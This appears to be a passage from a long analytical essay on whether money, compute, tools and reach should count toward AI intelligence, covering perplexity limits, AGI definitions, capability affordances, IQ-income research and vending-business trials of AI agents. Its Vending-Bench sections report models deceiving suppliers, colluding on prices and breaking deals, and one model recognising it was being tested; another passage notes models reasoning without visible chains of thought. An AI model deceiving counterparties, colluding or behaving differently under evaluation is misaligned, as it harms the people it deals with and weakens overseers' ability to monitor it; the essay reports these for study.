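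Perplexity is a very strict answer to the billion-dollar objection. Giving a system a bank account, more copies, a better harness or a longer chain of thought can't lower its perplexity. Money can lower it only if it is spent on a better base model.

### What perplexity leaves out

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own figures. He praised loss as a tool for research, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

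The first drawback is clear from the figures for four OpenAI models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The right-hand column is a general capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

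GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is well behind o3 on capability. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same prediction loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 reflects changes in both the model and the amount of inference compute it uses. Reinforcement learning altered o3's weights and taught it, among other things, to reason at length before answering, which takes more compute. Giving GPT-4o more compute would probably not have had the same effect. How much a model gains from extra compute is therefore a property of the model, and one that perplexity doesn't measure.

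In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best publicly available models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace would continue under a limit. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit forced those companies to put all their effort into other methods.

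Ivanov also gives an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z. It could still be extremely capable at everything else. Subtler tricks might let a company comply with a limit while its models improved. Comparing companies is difficult even without cheating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that scores depend on a model's training data and how it divides text into tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own code as the test, so outsiders can compare how fast their losses fell but not the losses themselves.

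Limiting perplexity might hold back the abilities that are hardest to monitor, even if it let others grow. This is a better argument for a limit than perplexity's resemblance to IQ. People can check a model's chain of thought for signs of dangerous plans only if the model writes its reasoning down, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. The argument fits Altman and Brockman's suggestion that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

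Companies could also limit computing power directly. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict how much of it companies use to make AI more capable. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to use the rest of their computing power for safety research. Under such a limit, a company could still improve its AI through better algorithms, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent gains.

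### Count it, fix it or plot it

Researchers testing an AI system can count its inference compute as part of the system, give every system the same amount of compute, or report its score at several amounts.

Counting compute as part of an AI system gives a realistic picture of what users and competitors will face. But the same weights would then become more intelligent whenever their owner paid for more compute. If a billion dollars buys enough compute, money again counts as intelligence, so this approach is better for describing a particular service than for measuring intelligence.

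Giving every system the same amount of computing power makes it easier to see what the weights contribute, but testers still have to choose a unit and an amount. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in a different order when computing power was measured in tokens than in dollars. A small amount favours models that answer quickly, and may hide an ability that appears only after hours of reasoning. Missing such an ability is a serious fault in a test of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, because a determined user may use far more computing power than the testers did.

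Reporting a curve, a practical version of Hanson's production function, avoids choosing a single budget. The curve shows which model is better at 72 cents per task, which is better at $3.26, and whether spending more still helps. It also separates the two effects of money, since training gives a model a new curve, while longer reasoning and more copies move it along its existing one. For most purposes this seems the best of the three approaches, although it costs more to produce and the results depend on the harness and the tasks.

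A curve is also little guide to budgets larger than those the testers tried. To measure the effect of running parallel copies, they could set a search problem whose answer they already know and run it with one agent, then ten, then a hundred. If the success rate had stopped rising by a hundred, they would have little reason to expect 950 to do much better. If it was still rising steeply, a test with one agent would badly underestimate what a company with a large data centre could do.

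## How do current definitions and tests of general AI treat money, tools and reach?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached *general AI* (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at about human level or above. He was talking about the new GPT-6 Astra, and he left readers to decide for themselves (The Next Web, 2026). People define AGI differently, and money makes some definitions much easier to meet than others. Under definitions based on work or profit, anything that helps a system earn counts, including its owner's brand. Definitions based on mental abilities leave the brand out, but a high score is then a poor guide to what a system with a large budget could do.

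Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman linked AGI to *computer use*, in which a model operates ordinary software as a person would. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes a demonstration video that included booking a tennis court. Booking a court takes skill with websites, but it may also take an account with the tennis club and a way to pay, which somebody has to give the model.

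### Work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can't meet this definition through wealth alone, because it has to do the work. But the charter doesn't specify how large a budget the system may use. The definition also makes whether a system counts as AGI depend on prices. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will account for less of the valuable work that the system has to do well.

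In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine definitions, including this one based on economic value. They liked its focus on results, but noted that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also objected that a system has to be in use before it can produce economic value. Suppose a model reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does, but the law requires a doctor to read every one. Hospitals will pay little for the model. Morris and colleagues wanted definitions to depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

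Microsoft and OpenAI needed a more precise definition because, for years, their partnership included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

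Profit depends on much more than the quality of a model. Two companies could sell the same model and each make $40 a year in profit from every subscriber. If one sells it through an app that people already have on their phones and signs up 50 million of them, it makes $2 billion a year and reaches $100 billion after 50 years. The other company is unknown and signs up a million people, so it would need 2,500 years. Under the profit test, the better-known company would achieve AGI much earlier with an identical model.

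*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects the $100 billion threshold because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. The threshold could also miss a brilliant system, because a company that gave it away would make no profit from it. When The Information published the figure, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term than as a definition. It marked the point at which early investors would have received their full share, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the money came from intelligence or advertising.

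Later agreements removed the clause in stages. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights would last until 2032 and cover models made after AGI. The companies gave no criteria for the panel and didn't say who would sit on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition hadn't changed, so the profit figure may still have applied then.

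OpenAI (2026) announced a further agreement on 27 April, under which it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The charter keeps its 2018 wording, although OpenAI's 2026 principles put less emphasis on AGI, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

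### From $100,000 to $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test that fixes an AI system's starting money at $100,000. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) suggested telling the system to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents.

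Suleyman called this the Modern Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. He intended it to test what a machine could achieve in the world, not whether it is "intelligent as such", and he expected systems to pass well before AGI. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he and his co-author Michael Bhaskar defined AGI in cognitive terms, as the point when AI "can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans".

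Every system starts with the same sum, so none can pass merely by having a rich owner. Other advantages still help. An established seller's account with thousands of good reviews will attract more buyers than a new one, and a manufacturer may offer better terms to a company it knows. To compare two AI systems, a tester would have to give them equally good accounts and contacts as well as equal cash.

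Luck is a bigger problem in a later version of the test. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Suleyman asked whether an agent could do this, without mentioning a retail platform. In a fair game, a program that bets at random until it has either lost its $100,000 or reached $1 million will pass one time in ten. Repeating the test would expose most of the lucky programs, since a random bettor has only a 1 per cent chance of passing twice in a row.

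Morris and colleagues liked that the test emphasizes a complex task people value in the real world, as many AI benchmarks do not. They also warned that aiming only at profit could create safety risks. For example, an agent might mislead customers or write fake reviews. Suleyman's word "legally" excludes some of this, provided somebody checks how the agent made the money.

### Definitions based on mental abilities

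Morris and colleagues proposed their own scale, which rates a system by how well it performs and the range of tasks it can handle. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. For each task, the comparison group is people with the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a model's English writing only with that of adults fluent and literate in English.

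This scale excludes physical strength and gives no credit for money. Its lowest level, for systems without AI, includes Amazon Mechanical Turk, where customers pay people to do small tasks online. By the same reasoning, a program that sent every question to paid workers would be very versatile but wouldn't be an AGI. But the scale gives credit for knowing when to ask a person for help. A system that does most of a job and pays an expert to check the difficult part would be using that ability, and spending money would also improve its result.

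Google DeepMind followed this with a more detailed testing plan in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people in the sample that the system beat.

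Legg co-authored both papers, which, unlike the goal-achievement definition, restrict AGI to cognitive abilities. The ten faculties don't include wealth or looks. They do include the part of charisma that involves understanding people, under social cognition, and control of a body, under generation. Burnell and colleagues describe generation as the ability to execute an output, distinct from deciding which one to produce. Aird would class much of what only helps carry out a plan as power, so the framework's dividing line is closer to McCarthy's than to Aird's.

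Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which grew partly out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallised intelligence. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

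Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. They also leave out specialised knowledge that is valuable mainly for earning money. But one of the ten abilities they measure is speed, which an owner can increase by buying faster hardware. GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 for speed. Burnell and colleagues measure response speed separately from the ten faculties they assess, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

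Hendrycks and colleagues say their cognitive score doesn't directly predict automation, though readers could easily mistake it for a measure of a system's likely effects. They give separate names to other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, such as "Self-Sustaining AI", which can acquire resources and operate indefinitely without help, and "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. A system might score well below 100 per cent and still run a profitable business, especially if its owner paid people to do the parts it was bad at.

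It is also unclear how much a system has to do unprompted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several types of AGI definition, praises one type for its precise comparison with a well-educated adult, but criticises it for not stating whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. A model that answers every question correctly but never starts a task could get the same score as one that can look after a company's accounts for a year.

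Under some definitions of more advanced AI, resources do matter. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes *superhuman AI* as better than the smartest individuals, in a fair comparison, at solving problems and working out what is true. It describes *superintelligence* as AI that no individual or real-world group can compete with in any practically important domain. Governments and companies compete using money, equipment and staff, so whether they could keep up with an AI system would depend partly on the resources it had.

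### Testing with tools or without them

The researchers who favour cognitive definitions disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that isolating the model is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testing the model alone would also be less informative about how the system performs in use.

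They admit that this awkwardly makes the intelligence they attribute to a model depend on its harness. They compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example of this dependence. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

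Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about search, which they call a "capability contortion" when it makes up for a weak memory. In their view, it hides the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training and its lack of any lasting memory of its own experiences. They say the same about very long inputs, which let a model work with a whole project at once but take a lot of computation and fail when a job lasts for weeks. On their account, a search engine resembles Otto's notebook as Baron would see it, because it makes up for something its user lacks.

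Morris and colleagues thought that whether people should have tools in a comparison with AI might depend on the task. They would judge a self-driving car's safety against that of a person using modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. Burnell and colleagues say that people in the comparison group should have at least the same tools as the AI system. This seems the best rule for comparing systems with people, because it removes the system's unfair advantage while still reflecting that people normally use tools. But Hendrycks and colleagues' approach of taking away the search engine is more useful for finding out why a system fails, because it shows what the model can't do alone.

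The table compares the definitions and tests by how resources could help a system pass.

| Definition or test | How money, tools or reach could help | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A larger budget can improve the system's work | OpenAI keeps the 2018 wording |
| Reported $100 billion threshold | Brand, sales network and capital all raise profit | Apparently ended with the agreement of April 2026 |
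| Suleyman's test | Everyone starts with the same cash, but reputation and contacts still help | Suleyman repeated it in January 2026 in a looser form |
| Levels of AGI | Help may come from tools, if the testers allow them | Google DeepMind added its more detailed framework in March 2026 |
| Cognitive framework | Built-in tools count, but people in the comparison get them too | Google DeepMind is developing tests for it |
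| Hendrycks and colleagues' definition | Faster hardware could raise the speed score | The 2025 paper scores models up to GPT-5 |

### Can a single scale measure general intelligence?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any of these abilities add up to one quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments "through the use of information", and argue that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weight the many possible goals and environments. Any formula that produces a single score will therefore have alternatives that are about as plausible and give very different results.

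Which of two systems scores higher overall can depend on how much each ability counts. Suppose one system scores 90 for language and 30 for spatial reasoning, and another scores 60 and 70. If both abilities count equally, the second system wins by 65 to 60. If language counts for three-quarters of the total, the first wins by 75 to 62.5. Taking human abilities as the standard doesn't settle the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it unfairly favours whatever our species is good at. Humans are poor at mental arithmetic, for example, and can't detect electric fields in water.

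They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle doesn't disprove an image classifier's intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't disprove ours. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

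The objection is less serious when the abilities are closely correlated. If every ability improves at about the same rate from one model to the next, most choices of weights will put the models in the same order. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in pretraining. But the choice of weights matters a great deal when two systems have very different strengths, like the pair in the example. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that a total can mislead. They say a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores, as Burnell and colleagues do, so in practice they disagree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel less than it seems.

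The phrase "through the use of information" excludes money only if people compare agents with equal funds. Suppose two investors read the same report and buy the same shares, one with $1,000 and the other with $1 million. If the shares rise by 10 per cent, the first gains $100 and the second $100,000. Both succeed by using information, and they use it equally well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise the reverse problem, where a system fails because it lacks resources. They say it would be unfair to conclude that a language model lacks general intelligence because its server failed in a desert with no power supply.

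### The same model with and without a bank account

People who audit AI systems have a vocabulary for this. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, use the word *affordances* for the resources and opportunities to influence the world that a system has available. They distinguish three senses of capability:

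- *Absolute capabilities* are what a system could do with any affordances somebody might give it.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* are what it can do now, plus what it could do after obtaining more affordances by itself.

Suppose that somebody asks a model to organise a dinner for forty people.

| What the model has | What it can do now | What it might obtain by itself |
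|---|---|---|
| A chat window | Write a plan and an invitation for somebody else to send | More access, if it persuades the user to grant it |
| A browser | Compare restaurants and send an enquiry | A free email account |
| A browser and a bank account | Book a restaurant and pay the deposit | The help of an event planner, for a fee |
| A browser, a bank account and a contact list | Invite the guests and keep track of their replies | Introductions to people the guests know |

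The model's weights are the same in every row, so its absolute capabilities and its score on a test of the model alone don't change. Its contextual capabilities grow with every row, and they are what the restaurant and the guests will notice. A billion dollars raises contextual capabilities in the same way.

A model's reachable capabilities depend on its intelligence as well as its starting position. A model that is good at persuasion might get from the first row to the third, while a weaker model with the same chat window would stay where it was. An auditor who tests a model without a bank account therefore can't assume it will never gain access to one, and has to check how well the model acquires new affordances, for instance by giving it a browser in a controlled setting to see if it can open an account.

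However, "any affordances" needs some limit. If the affordances include a staff of scientists who start work whenever they receive a signal, even a thermostat could run a laboratory. Absolute capability would then measure the staff rather than the system, and the billion-dollar objection would apply again. Auditors can avoid this by considering only affordances that leave the relevant thinking to the system, or that somebody might realistically give it.

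A poor interface can also hide a system's abilities. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice because many users couldn't write instructions that got the best out of it. They also separated capability from *autonomy*, with levels that run from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone. A more capable model makes greater autonomy possible, but its developers and users still decide how much to allow. If one company used a model to suggest payments and another used the same model to make them, the second would face risks that the first did not.

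### Users and tools in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both what a model can do and how widely people use it. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also add a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

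Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider in making that judgement. The first criteria are the number of parameters (the model's weights), the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used in training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission must also consider benchmark results and other evaluations, including of the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two criteria are the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The law presumes a high impact on the market once a company has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

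The EU AI Act's list of criteria for identifying general-purpose models with systemic risk groups tools with benchmark results as evidence of capability, but lists reach and user numbers separately. This makes sense because access to a browser lets a model do new things, while gaining a customer doesn't improve its answers. The Act's introductory text says that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. The law therefore treats reach mainly as a separate reason for concern, although it can lead to the same legal duties.

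The harm an AI system does can depend more on its reach than on its skill. Suppose 50 million people each ask a medical chatbot ten questions a day, and one answer in a million is dangerously wrong. That makes 500 dangerous answers a day. A much less accurate chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand dangerously wrong, but has only 1,000 users asking ten questions each, would give ten. The more accurate chatbot does more harm, which nobody could learn from a test of its medical knowledge without also knowing how many people use it.

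User numbers and a contact list are different kinds of reach. The chatbot's customers are the company's, and the model may have no way to contact them unless they write first. If the company lets the model message all of them, the customers become an affordance, and the model's contextual capabilities grow. Counting users can also miss a risk completely, because a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory has no registered users but could still affect people outside if it had a browser and a payment account.

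## How well does intelligence turn into money and influence, in people and in AI systems?

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to earn more, but test scores and income are only weakly related. Newer AI models usually earn more than older ones in a simulated business, but they lost money in recent trials where they had to win real customers by themselves. They are better at changing people's minds in conversation, and how persuasive they are depends more on the developer's training methods and instructions than on the size of the model.

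### Test scores and pay

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) compiles meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. One is Strenze's own 2007 meta-analysis of research that followed people over time. The table shows how strongly intelligence correlates with several kinds of success, some of which resemble the assets on Aird's list. A correlation of 1 means that two things always rise together in a fixed proportion, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise together.

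| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Studies or samples pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Educational attainment | .56 | 59 |
| Occupational attainment | .43 | 45 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | .25 | 65 |
| Income | .20 | 31 |
| Popularity in a group | .10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | .07 | 5 |
| Physical attractiveness | −.04 | 31 |

The correlation of .20 between test scores and income comes from data on 58,758 people, and it is weak. If test scores and incomes both followed a bell curve, we would expect someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of the population to earn more than about 58 per cent of it. Differences in test scores would account for only 4 per cent of the variation in income. Parents' income also correlated at .20 with people's own income.

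Some studies find a closer link. Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of .30 between their test scores and their later income, according to a textbook figure titled *Smart and rich?*. In studies of workers at single companies or in single occupations, the average correlation was .27.

Intelligence correlates about as strongly with leadership as with income, and hardly at all with attractiveness, which supports Aird's decision to list attractiveness as a separate asset. The correlation for negotiation is surprisingly low, but it comes from only 862 people. Popularity in a group is also a poor proxy for having powerful friends, which no meta-analysis on the list covers.

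Strenze describes three explanations for the link between intelligence test scores and success. One is that intelligent people are better at solving problems at work and in life. Another is that a comfortable home helps children do well both on tests and in their careers. The third is that colleges and employers select people by their scores, so a high score would help people succeed even if it measured nothing useful. The home environment can't be the whole explanation, because test scores still predict success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes. But family background also predicts success among people with similar scores. Much less research has examined how much of the link comes from selection by test score.

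### Do the highest earners have the highest scores?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) looked for a strong link between cognitive ability and pay among top earners, which a weak correlation across the whole population could hide. It used the records of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean (115 on a typical IQ scale). The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

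Linköping University (2023) reported a similar result for occupational prestige. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. The researchers suspected that luck played a major role at the top, along with the social environment a person was born into, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). They couldn't test this directly, and their data covered only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden.

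The economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish military test scores and found no plateau (*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, 2023). His strictest sample was 336,000 men with a test score and full earnings records from age 35 to 45. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings had an average score at about the 68th percentile. For the top 1 per cent of earners, the average score was at the 80th percentile, and 29 per cent of them received the highest of the test's nine grades.

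Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The top 1 per cent of earners scored one standard deviation above men with median earnings, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores. Reasoning ability therefore seems to be more a requirement for very high pay in those two countries than a guarantee of it.

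Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö called it a mystery in his draft, because the Swedish and Finnish curves look very similar for the lower 90 per cent of earners. Only one of the three countries shows the plateau, so it is hard to treat as a general fact about rich people. The difference does show that the link between ability and top pay can vary between neighbouring countries with similar economies.

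The Finnish army also asked conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and the desire to lead. Scores on this test rose with earnings in almost the same way as the cognitive scores, though the two tests correlated at only .41. So the men's earnings were about as closely related to traits that many people wouldn't call intelligence as to abilities that everyone would.

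### When people already have money

Wages are only part of how people get rich. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, compared wages with *capital income*, meaning interest, dividends and profits from selling assets. They matched the test scores of more than 1.2 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975 with tax records from 2005 to 2007. Higher scores went with more of both kinds of income, but the percentage difference was almost three times as large for capital income as for wages.

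Higher scorers also save more, but this explains little of the gap, which hardly changed when Bastani and colleagues accounted for earlier savings. Comparing brothers reduced the gap, but capital income still rose more than twice as steeply with scores as earnings did. Men with higher scores also tended to get a higher rate of return on their wealth.

A small difference in returns becomes a large difference in wealth if it lasts. Suppose two brothers each inherit a million kronor, and one earns 3 per cent a year while the other earns 4. After 30 years the first has 2.4 million and the second 3.2 million. In Hanson's terms, money and intelligence are two inputs to the same production function, and more of one makes the other more productive, so the same intelligence can produce much more when its owner has a billion dollars.

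Pay can also rise without any change in the people who receive it. Böhm's *Since You’re So Rich, You Must* studied the rapid growth of finance wages, using American data and Swedish records that include measures of cognitive and other abilities. It found no evidence that the talent of finance workers had improved, on average or at the top. It attributes the wage growth to larger *rents*, which are payments beyond what it would take to keep workers in their jobs. Someone who judged ability by income would have concluded that finance workers were becoming more intelligent.

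### Rich countries and high scores

In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence matters far more for countries than for individuals. He reports a strong link between a country's average test score and its income per person, and says that countries with higher scores have grown exceptionally fast. But people with higher scores earn only slightly more than their neighbours, a contrast he calls "the paradox of IQ".

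Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* objects that averaging alone could make the national link look stronger than the individual one. Suppose a person's income depends a little on intelligence, with the correlation of .20 that Strenze found, and otherwise on luck and circumstances. In a group of 10,000 people, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, so two groups whose average intelligence scores differ by one standard deviation would differ by about 0.2 standard deviations in average income, give or take a hundredth or two. If we plotted many such groups, they would lie almost exactly on a line, even though nobody in them had affected anybody else.

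That explains why the points might lie close to a line, but not why the line for countries is so steep. Jones attributes the steepness to cooperation. In ten-round games he ran, groups made up entirely of high-scoring players cooperated five times as much as the average group. He argues that such people also build better institutions, which benefit everyone in the country.

The reviewer's other objection is that prosperity could be causing the higher test scores, because richer countries can give children better food, health care and schools, all of which may raise scores. Jones himself describes how scores rise as countries develop, but the reviewer found no evidence in the book against this explanation. Researchers also dispute the quality of the test data from many poor countries. The national figures are therefore weak evidence of how much intelligence adds to wealth.

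Jones's idea about cooperation still points to a gap in the studies of individuals, which correlate people's test scores with their own incomes and so leave out the benefits their work brings to others. An engineer who designs a safer bridge, for example, may earn a normal salary while thousands of other people get most of the benefit.

### Gaps larger than any between people

Yudkowsky's question about how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund shows the danger of extending these correlations beyond humans. If a chimpanzee could be placed seven standard deviations below the human average on an intelligence test, a correlation of .20 would predict an income 1.4 standard deviations below average, which is still higher than the incomes of about 8 per cent of people. A real chimpanzee would earn nothing, because it couldn't read a contract or understand what a fund is for.

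Nearly all the people in these studies could talk, use their hands, sign contracts and open bank accounts, so the differences in their incomes didn't come from lacking these abilities altogether. Their incomes differed partly because of intelligence and partly because of other factors, such as inheritance, health and choice of job. A much larger gap in intelligence may matter far more.

For the same reason, we can't use the correlation to predict how much a system far more intelligent than people would earn. It might discover ways of making money that no human has thought of, or it might run into limits that more thinking doesn't remove, such as the time customers take to trust a new company. AI systems also differ from people in ways the studies didn't cover. Many copies of an AI system can work at once, but in the trials described below, people had to arrange bank accounts for the systems.

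### A year with a vending machine

More direct evidence comes from giving AI systems money and seeing what they do with it. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents as business managers, built a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2* in which each model gets $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The model searches for suppliers, bargains by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the model's bank balance at the end of the year.

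By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, about 31 times its starting capital. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 and GPT-5.5 had $7,524. The record has risen by about $822 a month. According to Andon Labs, the leading models work steadily all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

GPT-6 Astra had the best result, but a good strategy could earn four times as much, or roughly $63,000, by making around $206 a day for about ten months of the year.

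Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than for its predecessor, Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognised the test, had come across the paper describing it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were traps. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low score may therefore reflect suspicion and caution more than a lack of business skill.

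Honesty also affects the balance. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. A real supplier might sue or tell others, so the models might make less profit outside the simulation.

A model's earnings also depend on its competitors. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 on its own but $10,530 when it shared a location with machines run by the other two models. In an earlier contest between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

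The final balance also leaves out the cost of the model's output, typically 60 to 100 million tokens over the simulated year. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, those tokens would cost $600 to $1,000, more than the business started with.

### Real customers

The simulation provides a machine in a place where people already walk past and buy things, an advantage that most new businesses lack. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* removed this advantage. Three models each started five real businesses from their own ideas, including a same-day printing service for funeral programmes. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The models could create helper agents, but they couldn't contact strangers uninvited or ask people for help. The businesses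 opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

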